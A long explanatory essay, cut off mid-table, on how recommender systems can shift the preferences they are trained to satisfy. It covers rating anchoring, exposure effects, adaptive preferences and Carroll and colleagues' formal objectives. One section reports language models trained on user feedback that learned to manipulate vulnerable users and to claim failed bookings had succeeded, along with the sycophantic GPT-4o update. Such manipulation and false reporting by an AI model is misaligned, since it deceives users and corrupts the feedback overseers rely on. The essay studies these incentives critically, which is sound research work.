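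The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that after a year on her ranked feed, the midnight viewer picks clips from a test menu 60 per cent of the time. Given the same menu, she would have picked them 50 per cent of the time after a year of random recommendations and 65 per cent after a year on a chronological feed. Her ranked feed has increased her taste for clips relative to random recommendations but reduced it relative to the chronological feed.

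A random feed isn't neutral either, since it shows more of whatever creators upload most. In the 2022 simulation, users drifted even under random recommendations, towards the region opposite the one the trained systems favoured. A penalty measured against this kind of baseline would also count against welcome changes, such as the jazz listener's new taste for difficult records.

Engineers must also decide what to protect. Farquhar and colleagues treated loyalty as robust, which left their system free to increase how often people visit. That seems fair if people return because the service is good. But experiments suggest that social media use is partly habit-forming, and someone who wants to spend less time on her phone might mind a stronger habit more than a change in her taste in videos.

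Deciding to protect "preferences" still leaves open which preferences to protect. Carroll and colleagues infer preferences from choices, and acknowledge that these may not capture what people want in the long term. In such a model, the midnight viewer's initial preferences would be the ones that led her to watch forty minutes of celebrity clips. If the recommender helped her spend those evenings reading history, as she had decided on Sunday afternoon that she wanted to, it would be penalized for departing from her initial preferences.

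## Are survey answers and considered judgements safer targets than clicks?

Asking people what they think of a video can reveal preferences that their clicks don't. The midnight viewer gave her celebrity clips only two stars out of five, so a recommender trained on her ratings would be more likely to show her something else. Ratings can also clarify some cases that viewing time leaves ambiguous, such as when someone watches a video because they hate it. But even if ratings measure a viewer's current opinions better, they aren't necessarily a safer target for a system that can influence those opinions.

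### The same path with a different last step

If engineers replace clicks with star ratings, the route through the user's interests becomes

item shown → hidden interests → later ratings → later reward

Replacing clicks with survey answers or considered judgements changes only the final measurement, so recommendations still affect the reward through the user's interests. The theorem from Carroll and colleagues applies equally whether the reward is a click or a judgement the user reaches after an hour's thought.

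Suppose she would give every history video four stars and every clip two, but after ten clips she would give clips 4.5. (These figures are invented.) The earlier break-even formula, with stars in place of click rates, gives

N = 10 × (4.5 − 2) / (4.5 − 4) = 50

A recommender that counts the stars from more than 50 items therefore gains by showing her nothing but clips. In the outrage example, the policies tied at 15 items. Ratings can reduce the gain from changing a user, because the system loses more at the start by showing her things she dislikes, but it can still gain overall.

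If something on the screen influences her answer, a system can also raise the rating a user gives without changing her interests.

### Ratings move towards the number on the screen

Many recommenders display a prediction of how much the user will like an item. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested whether this prediction affects the rating the user then gives. They asked people to re-rate films they had rated before. Without a prediction, most people answered consistently. When people saw a "prediction" one point above or below their original rating, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction.

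These people were rating films from memory, so the number may have influenced what they remembered. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, removed that possibility by having people rate something they had just watched. Their earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), gives the detailed results.

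In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them also saw a rating of either 4.5 or 1.5 stars, which the researchers had made up but attributed to a recommender.

| Rating shown | Shown before the episode | Shown after the episode | Shown before, described as tentative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 stars | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 stars | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |

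People who saw no rating gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. Among those who saw one before the episode, people shown the high number rated it 0.7 stars (about 0.7 standard deviations) higher than people shown the low number. The gap was nearly as large when the number appeared after the episode, so the number seems to have affected viewers as they decided what to answer, and can't have worked mainly by putting them in the mood to enjoy the show. When the researchers described the system as at an early stage of development, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars. With about 30 people in each group, a gap that small could be due to chance.

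A second experiment used a working recommender and shifted its predictions up or down by 1.5 stars. Viewers who saw inflated predictions rated shows 0.52 stars higher, relative to the system's unaltered predictions, than viewers who saw deflated ones. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star added to or subtracted from the prediction moved their ratings by an average of 0.35 stars.

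A recommender rewarded for high ratings would therefore gain by inflating the predictions it displays. Adding 1.5 stars to each prediction would raise ratings by about half a star per joke without making the jokes any funnier. But the tentative system had little influence, and Cosley and colleagues found that users can detect systems that manipulate predictions. These findings suggest that a system that exaggerated too much might lose users' trust and, with it, its influence on their ratings.

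A recommender rewarded for accuracy could also gain from users adjusting their ratings towards its predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues warn that this would make the predictions look more accurate than they are. If a user would have given a joke three stars but sees a prediction of four and gives it 3.35, the system's error falls from 1 to 0.65. Their data suggest a smaller benefit in practice. If every rating moved 35 per cent of the way to the prediction, displaying honest predictions should have reduced the scatter of ratings around them by about a third. In the joke experiment the scatter fell only from 1.07 to 0.97 stars, and in the second television experiment it did not fall at all.

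All these experiments measured answers within minutes of the number appearing, so they show that displayed predictions can sway what people report, but not that anyone liked the sitcom more a week later. The distorted ratings can still have a lasting effect, because the system stores them and uses them for later recommendations. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later paper from the same group, describes this as contamination of the system's inputs.

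Showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers can reduce the bias, but none of the displays tested in the same paper removed it completely. Correcting the ratings afterwards is harder. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls this approach "very problematic", probably because the bias differs so much between users and items. The simplest precaution is to collect ratings on a screen that shows no prediction. This stops the prediction from influencing the rating directly, but a feed can still change the rating the user would give without seeing a prediction.

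### Liking what one has seen before

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) proposed that repeatedly encountering a thing makes people like it more, even if nobody rewards them for it or argues in its favour. Some of his evidence was correlational. For example, words with pleasant meanings are more common than words with unpleasant ones, though this may only mean that people prefer to talk about pleasant things. His experiments tested the idea more directly by varying how often people saw nonsense words and unfamiliar symbols. People judged the ones they had seen more often to have more favourable meanings.

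This could matter for ratings of things a user dislikes at first, such as the viewer's two-star clips. Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, found that exposure improved people's responses even to initially negative stimuli, unless something unpleasant accompanied every exposure.

Montoya and colleagues (2017) combined 268 estimates from 81 articles of how exposure affects people's evaluations. On average, liking followed an inverted U, rising with the first exposures and falling after many. They found this curve for images of all kinds but not for sounds.

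The downward part of the curve, where boredom sets in, limits how far a system rewarded with ratings can gain by strengthening any one taste, but it doesn't remove the reward for strengthening tastes. Suppose n exposures to one presenter raise a viewer's rating of him by 0.1n − 0.002n² stars. The gain peaks at 1.25 stars after 25 exposures and disappears at 50. A system that had learned this curve could show her one presenter about 25 times and then move on to another, raising her rating of each.

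It is uncertain how much of this applies to feeds. People rating a nonsense word have almost nothing to go on except having seen it before, whereas a video also has a plot, a presenter and a point of view. Most of these experiments also collected ratings soon after the exposures, so they are better evidence about short-term liking than about lasting taste.

### Choosing can change what people value

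A reflective preference, such as the viewer's Sunday decision to read history, may be a better target than a quick rating because it should depend less on the number or face she saw last. But people reflect partly on their past choices, and researchers have long debated whether choosing something makes a person value it more.

In the classic experiment (Brehm, 1956), participants rated several household products, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. Ratings usually rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one. Psychologists took this to show that people change their preferences to match their choices.

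Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the same pattern would appear even if preferences never changed. Suppose a viewer's true liking for two documentaries is 3.4 and 2.6 stars, but her ratings vary a little from day to day, and at first she gives both a 3. She then chooses the first because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her answers will average 3.4 and 2.6. The gap has grown from 0 to 0.8 stars, but only because her choice reflected a difference in liking that her first ratings had missed.

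Chen and Risen demonstrated the problem by having people rate the options twice before choosing. The ratings still moved apart in favour of the option people later chose, although a choice can't affect ratings that came before it. The finding undermined decades of experiments, but choices could still have a real effect alongside the statistical one.

Later experiments separated the effect of choosing from the preferences people already had. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked people to choose between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen too briefly to see. The screen had shown nonsense, so existing preferences couldn't have guided the choice. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had picked for them. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice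 Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, combined 43 studies designed to avoid mistaking existing preferences for an effect of choosing, and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

There is some evidence that this change lasts. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) still detected it when they retested people two and a half to three years later. But people don't come to want everything they click on. Kanwal and Tran (2026) note in *Constructive Alignment*, a review of research on how preferences form, that the effect occurs most often when a person's initial preferences are weak or uncertain.

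Weak preferences are common in a feed, where users constantly see items they have never heard of. The recommender selects the options they choose from. If a viewer has no preference between two celebrity clips it offers, picking one may make her value it slightly more, and a careful survey some weeks later would correctly record that new preference as her own.

### Giving reasons for an answer one never gave

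Reflection usually involves reasons, but experiments on choice blindness cast doubt on whether a person who can defend a judgement holds it firmly. In these experiments, researchers secretly replace a person's answer with a different one and see whether the person notices.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, did this during a Swedish general election. Voters said how they intended to vote and filled in a questionnaire on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The experimenters used sleight of hand to alter enough answers to place each voter in the opposite camp, then asked the voters to explain the altered answers. The voters noticed no more than 22 per cent of the alterations, and 92 per cent accepted the altered overall score. Afterwards, 48 per cent were willing to consider switching between left and right.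 That figure includes some who were undecided from the start, and it reflects what people said at the end of the experiment, not how they voted.

In a follow-up study, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found that people's attitudes had moved towards the false answers and that part of the shift remained a week later. The shift was larger when people had given reasons for the answers they thought were theirs. A week is much longer than the few minutes in the rating experiments, but it doesn't show that the change is permanent.

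The closest recommenders normally come to forging users' survey answers is telling users what their tastes are. Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders do this, so that someone whose viewing history implies a love of 1970s musicals can say whether that is right. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but if voters can accept and defend a false account of their politics, some users will probably accept a false account of their taste in films, especially if the app asks them to explain it. It would be safer to ask the user to describe her tastes before showing her the system's version.

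### When the question helps to make the answer

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argued that people often have no ready-made preference. They work one out when asked, and the method of asking affects the result. In his best-known evidence, people are offered a 90 per cent chance of £10 or a 10 per cent chance of £80. Many choose the first bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, many of the same people put a higher price on the second. Their answers differ because they focus more on the chance of winning when choosing a bet and more on the size of the prize when pricing one.

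Franklin and colleagues point out that people judge the same object differently when they compare it with alternatives and when they consider it alone. A platform therefore has to decide whether to ask a user which of two videos she prefers or how many stars each deserves, and neither method is obviously correct. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, though the two figures conveyed the same information. They conclude from such work that measuring a preference influences how it forms.

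If the platform then trains the recommender on the answers, the survey's wording partly determines what the recommender learns to supply. A system that can also choose when to send the survey has more influence, because it could learn to send it just after a user's favourite programme and never after an hour of clips. An engineer can prevent this particular abuse by fixing the wording and timing in advance.

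Slovic's argument is compatible with people giving consistent answers. In the experiment by Cosley and colleagues, people who re-rated films they knew gave much the same ratings as before when the screen showed no prediction. Construction matters most when the options are unfamiliar or the question requires a trade-off that the person has never had to make, such as whether the midnight viewer would rather spend the next year on history than on celebrities.

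### Training on approval

In the examples so far, people influenced other people's answers, sometimes with made-up predictions. Recent work on chatbots examines learning systems that are rewarded for explicit approval. Chatbots write what the user sees, so they can tailor flattery to the individual, whereas a feed must choose from existing items. The evidence is therefore more relevant to the incentive created by rewarding approval than to the methods a feed could use.

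In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models played roles such as therapist, adviser and booking assistant. They reliably learned harmful ways of getting approval. Some encouraged users' destructive habits, and some booking assistants told users that failed reservations had gone through.

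In the most troubling result, only 2 per cent of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, and the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. An average satisfaction score would hardly reveal this. If manipulation raised approval among those users from 50 to 100 per cent, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, which would look like an ordinary improvement. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

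The users in that study were language models playing roles, and the researchers had decided which of them were vulnerable. A case involving real users followed within a year, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also included several other changes, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

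*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sycophancy changes the people who approve of it, which neither of these cases shows. Its experiments involved 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. A system trained on such ratings would be rewarded for responses that changed how people judged their own conflicts. The experiments measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, so they don't establish that the change lasted.

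### Slower targets

There is still a good case for considered judgements. A target can be safer even if the system can change it, as long as doing so takes more effort than the gain would justify, and some preferences probably do change slowly. Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants from longer-term commitments and from values, which tend to persist. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a fast-food restaurant, which may change what a passer-by wants to eat but not her wish to be healthy.

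If changing the viewer's ratings took 500 clips instead of ten, the change would break even at 2,500 items instead of 50, according to the break-even formula. A recommender trained on sessions of a few hundred items would never learn that the change was worthwhile.

This advantage depends on how often the platform can collect such judgements. A company can record clicks every second, but it can't ask users to spend hours reflecting every week. In practice it would train a model to predict users' reflective answers from their behaviour, and reward the recommender according to those predictions. The recommender might then change users' behaviour in ways that raise the predictions without changing their considered opinions.

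### Auditing with surveys and training on them

A company can avoid much of this by training the recommender on something else and using the survey only to check what the recommender has done to its users. The survey can still mislead, but the recommender hasn't been trained to improve the answers.

The separation is a matter of degree. If the company rejects a version that does badly in the survey and tries again, it is using the survey to select between versions. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests showed that selection between copies can produce behaviour that ordinary training would not. Suppose a company trains twenty versions and releases the one with the highest survey score. It has selected partly for real quality, partly for luck, and partly for any effect a version has on how people answer. Luck alone would put the top score among twenty equally good versions nearly 1.9 standard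 errors above the average. A second survey of different users would reveal a lucky score, but a version that leads its users to give higher marks would score well again.

Even so, one choice among twenty exerts far less pressure than millions of training updates, each of which can move the policy a little towards whatever raises the survey scores. The pressure is weaker still if the company uses the survey only to reject options that fall below a pass mark fixed in advance, and changes the questions from time to time.

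An audit also needs a baseline, because users whose views the feed has already changed may rate it favourably. The company would have to randomly assign some users to a different feed for the same period, then survey both groups, including people who have since left. Both groups would answer the same questions on a screen without predictions. A difference between their answers would show that the feed had affected people's considered views, but not which group was better off.

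The survey must also measure something other than what training rewards. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested it on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and released the update, although it had just trained the model partly to win that approval.

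## Does satisfaction count if people have adapted to what they are shown?

Even a well-designed survey that users answer honestly can miss a loss. If a feed leaves something out for long enough, a user may stop wanting it, and can then truthfully report that the feed gives her everything she wants. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms it by adjusting her wants to the options she has. They have mostly discussed such preferences in cases of poverty and oppression, so it isn't obvious how much of the discussion applies to videos.

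### The fox and the grapes

The standard account comes from the social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), and a slightly different version appeared as an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). Elster's title refers to the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we judge a situation only by whether people get what they want, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

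The philosopher Richard Holton notes in his preface to a later edition of Elster's book that the fable doesn't quite fit the problem. A fox who thinks ripe grapes are sour has a false belief, but a fox who stops wanting grapes has made no mistake that anyone could correct.

In Elster's account, this happens without the fox deciding anything. It is frustrating to want things one can't have, and an unconscious process relieves the frustration by changing the want. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately sets out to change their own wants, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. A planner acts on a second-order preference. (*Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn, 2011) explains the difference by covert influence, meaning influence of which the person is necessarily unaware.)

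The results also tend to differ. Elster describes a man in an imperfect marriage who may dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Adaptation usually works in the first way, by devaluing what is out of reach, and it often goes too far. But Elster admits that in general we can tell the two apart only by how the want was formed.

He also needs to distinguish adaptation from learning. Suppose a farm worker who was reluctant to leave the countryside moves to a city and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life offers, moving him back won't by itself undo the change, but if he has merely got used to the city, he will get used to the countryside again. One possible test, then, is to restore the earlier situation, such as by putting the grapes within the fox's reach, and see whether the earlier preference returns.

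Elster doesn't treat the test as conclusive. An addiction may also survive a return to the earlier situation, and people can lose a preference they acquired by learning. Mongin (1991), assessing Elster's work, imagines a farmer who has worked in a city and goes home out of nostalgia. The farmer may be acting on what he has learned about both places, or he may be unable to break an old habit, and an observer would see the same behavior in either case.

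### Contented people who are badly off

Elster's definition concerns only how a preference arose. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum add that people with adaptive preferences can be badly off even if they feel content. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes Sen as saying that a hungry, ill and homeless person may still score high on happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies".

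In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women she met in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much more discontented and protested to the local government, but they were glad of the changes and wouldn't have gone back. The programme might have looked like a failure in a survey of their satisfaction with their living conditions.

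Nussbaum judges how well off people are by a standard independent of their feelings, a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and well nourished. She can therefore say that these women were badly off even before they said so themselves. She also takes people's own opinions into account, and it matters to her argument that the women preferred their new situation to the old one once they had experienced both.

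### Equal scores for a narrow feed and a broad one

Suppose a video app asks users each month how satisfied they are with their feed, on a scale of 0 to 100, and trains its recommender to raise the answers. One user starts with three interests: cookery, history and music. She gives 80 to a feed that covers everything she wants and takes off 10 points for each interest she misses. A broad feed would show her all three. A narrow feed shows her only cookery, and she gradually loses interest in the rest. (The figures are invented.)

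| Month | What she misses on the narrow feed | Score for the narrow feed | Score for the broad feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | History and music | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | History | 70 | 80 |
| 3 onwards | Nothing | 80 | 80 |

From the third month, both feeds score 80. On the broad feed she would have three interests and see videos about all of them, and on the narrow feed she has one and sees videos about that. On this measure, a company comparing the feeds in month three would have no reason to choose the broad one, and might prefer the narrow one if cookery videos were cheaper to supply. Holton describes the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt without limit, so whatever we do will satisfy them.

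A system that added up the scores from the beginning would count the 30 points that the narrow feed lost in the first two months, but this would protect the user only a little. Someone who wants only cookery may be easier to please, so suppose the narrow feed scores 83 a month from the third month on. Both feeds then total 960 points after a year, and the narrow feed is ahead from then on.

Lower satisfaction scores could also discourage the company from widening the feed later. Suppose it starts to include an occasional history video in month six. The user remembers that she likes history, finds there isn't enough of it, and lowers her score from 80 to 70. Elster's essay describes a similar pattern among American soldiers, who were more frustrated with the promotion system in the services where promotion was more likely. He suggests that frequent promotions may have released soldiers from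 adaptive preferences, though he also mentions another explanation, that frequent promotions raised excessive hopes.

Elster accepts that someone who could measure amounts of satisfaction could compare a city life with city preferences to a country life with country preferences. But a user's score may not measure the amount of satisfaction if she gives it relative to what she currently wants. For the user of the narrow feed, an 80 for cookery alone may represent less enjoyment than an 80 for all three subjects. If she does enjoy her evenings just as much, anyone who thinks she is worse off has to appeal to something else, such as the value of having several interests or what she would choose after trying both feeds.

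### How far the analogy holds

The philosopher Serene Khader, whose definition Robeyns quotes, reserves the term "adaptive preference" for one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions bad for her flourishing, and that we don't think she would have formed in better ones. A taste for cookery videos over history videos doesn't qualify, because people can flourish without history videos. A preference would come much closer if a feed had led someone to give up on finding work or medical treatment. For most feeds, though, we have no standard for judging a contented viewer badly off that is as widely accepted as adequate food and clean water.

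The user also still has other options. The fox can't reach the grapes, but the user can type "history" into the search box. Mongin complains that Elster was slow to separate preferences that depend on what a person can get from preferences that depend on the situation she is in. Elster mentions a man who prefers Paris when he is in London and London when he is in Paris. Mongin points out that this man can leave either city whenever he likes, so his preference depends on where he is, not on what he can get. The user is in a similar position, because the feed has changed what she is shown without changing what she can get.

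Still, people can take an option only if it comes to mind. When she has an hour in the evening and the app fills the screen with cookery, she will watch history only if she thinks of it and bothers to look for it. She can't search for a kind of programme she has never heard of. Robeyns notes that someone may also have an option and wrongly believe it is closed to her. The midnight viewer was in this position after her two failed searches.

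There is evidence from outside social media that people's pasts affect whether they use options open to them. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. Staying at school is a much more important choice than watching a documentary, but the example shows that people can adapt to their circumstances even when other options are open to them.

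Users may also adapt differently from Elster's fox, who turns against the grapes because he is frustrated. A user who hasn't seen a history video for months may have forgotten about history, in which case she should have nothing against it. A user who had searched for history videos and found none might instead have decided that history is boring.

The analogy is also too weak in one respect. Elster argues that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but that this benefit doesn't explain the contentment, which arises because the subjects themselves find frustration hard to bear. With a recommender, the benefit to the system can be part of the explanation, because training over a long enough horizon can favour narrow feeds if they score higher once users have adapted.

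The analogy therefore gives good reason to think that highly satisfied users may still have lost something, but little reason to assume that they have been harmed.

### In defence of adapting

Adapting to one's options is often sensible. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), argues that people who give up a want they can't satisfy avoid disappointment and are freer to pursue other things. He notes that even Nussbaum thinks we are better off for having given up the childhood wish to fly. This argument is weaker for the user of the narrow feed, because history videos are within her reach and she didn't need to stop wanting them in order to be happy. But she has only so many free evenings, and she might reasonably prefer one interest she follows closely to three she neglects.

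Donald Bruckner's defence is broader. In a passage that Breakey quotes, he proposes that an adaptive preference is rational if the person who holds it would endorse it on reflection. It can be rational even if she didn't acquire it autonomously, provided she has good reason to keep it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her, even if her parents were wrong to force her.

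By this test, the cookery fan's preference may be rational. She might look back on a year of cookery videos and be glad she spent her time that way, because of the dishes she can now make. But the result depends on what she knows when she examines the preference. If she has forgotten that she used to enjoy history, she is unlikely to find anything wrong with a feed that leaves it out. Her endorsement would mean more if she gave it after seeing some history videos again.

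According to Robeyns, Khader warns of three ways an observer can wrongly conclude that someone's preferences are adaptive. The observer may mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind, misread a trade-off between different parts of a good life, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class.

An engineer could easily make all three mistakes about a feed. A user may watch short clips because her phone connection can't handle longer ones. She may choose something undemanding because she has just finished a night shift and needs rest more than information. Or the engineer may look down on celebrity gossip. Robeyns thinks adaptive preferences are real, but cites David Clark's conclusion, from development research, that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support. A company that assumed its contented users had all adapted could use that as an excuse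 to ignore what they say.

In a broad sense, learning to like something new is also adaptation. People tend to take up what is available, and someone who moves to the coast may start sailing and lose interest in the hills. If the cookery videos taught our user to notice what makes good pastry difficult, her interests have become narrower but also deeper. Elster would call this learning rather than adaptation, but the scores in the table would be the same. The company needs evidence besides her satisfaction to tell whether she has learned or adapted.

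### Restoring the missing options

A platform can run a version of Elster's test on users who have had a narrow feed for a year. It would randomly assign half of them to a wider feed for four weeks and keep the rest on the narrow one, then compare what the two groups choose from the same menu.

Suppose the share of choices that go to history was 30 per cent before the feed narrowed and 10 per cent after the year. If it rises to 25 per cent among users with the wider range and stays at 10 per cent among the others, the wider range seems to have increased interest in history. The four weeks may have revived an old interest or created a new one, since people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. The platform can check this by including a subject that these users never cared about, such as gardening.

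| Subject | Before narrowing | After a year of cookery | After four weeks of the wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Gardening | 5% | 5% | 10% |

In this invented example, gardening gains 5 percentage points and history gains 15. If exposure alone affects both subjects equally, about 10 of the 15 points come from an interest users already had. The platform could then let them choose which feed to keep. A user who has recently used both feeds and chooses the wider one is somewhat like the women in Andhra Pradesh, who knew both situations and wouldn't go back. Her choice is more informative than her earlier score of 80, even if she now gives the wider feed a lower score.

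The platform also avoids a difficulty that Mongin finds in Elster's theory. In one of Elster's examples, people compare the industrial society they live in with a fairer one that never existed, and Mongin doubts that we can generally expect people to evaluate mere possibilities. A platform doesn't have to ask users to imagine the missing videos, because it can show them. (It can't show the ones that nobody made because narrow feeds left them without an audience.)

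The test will miss some losses. If the user's interest in history doesn't return, she may have learned that she prefers cookery, or she may have formed a strong habit or lost the interest for good. In that last case, the test would not detect the feed's most lasting effect. Four weeks may also be too short. Breakey thinks sour grapes reverse quickly because the original want is still there under an acquired dislike, but a forgotten interest may take longer to recover.

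The test also cannot reveal interests that a user never had but would have developed on a broader feed, because she has no earlier preference that could return. If she comes to like something new during the four weeks, the comparison with gardening would subtract this as an effect of exposure, even though she may have discovered something she values. If an old interest does return, this shows that her preferences had adapted to the feed, but not that she was wrong to be content with it.

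Frequent testing would also have a drawback. Elster considers a policy of letting people try alternatives without committing to them, and warns that those who spent every second year in the countryside would make better-informed choices but have less character. Similarly, a platform that kept interrupting a keen cook with history and music might prevent her from getting far with anything.

As with survey audits, the platform would have to keep the results out of training. If the recommender were rewarded whenever old interests failed to return, training would favor recommendations that made users lose those interests permanently.

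## Should a person's earlier or later preferences count?

The user of the narrow feed began with three interests and ended with one. The broad feed is better by her earlier preferences, and the two feeds are equally good by her later ones. Even if both sets of preferences are honest, well informed and firmly held, a system that aims to satisfy them needs a rule for which set to satisfy. The rule will also affect who she becomes, because the system can influence how she changes.

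In their 2024 work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues set out this problem formally and compare eight possible rules.

### A decision process with changing preferences

The usual model behind reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *dynamic-reward* decision process, which has five parts:

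- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ (capital theta), the states of mind that the person could reach
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the person move to s′ and θ′ after action a
- Rθ(s, a, s′), the reward for a step, with a separate function for each θ in Θ

A state of mind, θ, covers everything that affects how the person rates the system's actions, including moods and beliefs as well as tastes. Under the rule T, an action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ determines how the person rates every possible step, including steps they would take in a different state of mind. A sober man, for example, can have firm views about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk, whatever he will say at the time.

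Carroll and colleagues prove that a single reward function that takes the person's state of mind into account is enough once someone has chosen an objective. But this doesn't help anyone choose the objective. A programmer who lets the reward follow the person's current state of mind has in effect already decided to count current preferences.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected total when Rθ is used to score every step. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ. In that case, someone has to decide which of the person's possible preferences count. Otherwise, the system can follow a policy that is optimal for all of them.

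### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The earlier example of Bob, the possible conspiracy theorist, shows how the ambiguity arises. Suppose he starts as an ordinary user. At each step, the system can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original state of mind.

| Rated by | Leaving him alone | Showing him conspiracy theories |
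|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Changed preferences | −100 | 100 |

The best policy under the user's original preferences is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer. The best policy under his changed preferences is always to show them, even if he stops believing. No policy is optimal under both, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

Now suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. The first push gets −100 points because he still has his original preferences, and each later push gets 100. Over h steps, the total is −100 + 100(h − 1) if the system converts him and 10h if it leaves him alone.

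| Steps | Leaving him alone | Converting him |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob therefore pays over any horizon longer than two steps, much as the shift to outrage clips paid for itself after 15 items.

One defence of the conversion is that the changed Bob gains far more than the original Bob loses. This makes the large assumption that 100 points mean the same to both. If the original Bob minds so much, perhaps he should have rated the first push lower than −100, but he would have to lower his rating further for each extra step the system plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues point out that if he may adjust his ratings to get his way, the changed Bob may do the same, and neither would have a reason to stop.

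### The unhappy poet

A system can go wrong by always following a person's original preferences, though Bob's case may suggest that it should. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, and would want this even if it made him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate every step of it at −10.

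Suppose that before Derek starts, he rates each step of a poet's life at 10 and each step of his present life at 0. (These two figures are invented.) An assistant that serves his initial preferences would score a hundred steps of poetry at 1,000 points, although Derek would by then rate nearly all of them at −10. It would give the same score if he came to rate them at −1,000, because the score doesn't include his later ratings.

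Serving Derek's initial preferences changes them, because he can fulfil his ambition only by living a life that ends it. An assistant whose score depends only on those initial preferences gains nothing from the change itself.

An assistant has some reason to encourage a man who wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. But if he comes to hate writing and the assistant keeps him at it for years, it is serving a wish he no longer has.

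### Eight objectives

In the rules compared here, Rₜ(θ) is the rating that a person in state of mind θ gives to step t. The person's state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₕ at the end, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Each sum runs over all the steps up to the horizon, and the system maximises the sum's expected value.

| Objective | Formula | Motivation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
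| Real-time | Σ Rₜ(θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards changes that raise later ratings |
| Final | Σ Rₜ(θₕ) | People often judge best in hindsight | Ignores every objection the person has since lost |
| Initial | Σ Rₜ(θ₀) | A system shouldn't gain by changing the person | Entrenches old preferences, or serves them at the later person's expense |
| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σθ P(θₜ = θ under π₀) × Rₜ(θ) | People also change without the system | Can't recognise an improvement on the natural course |
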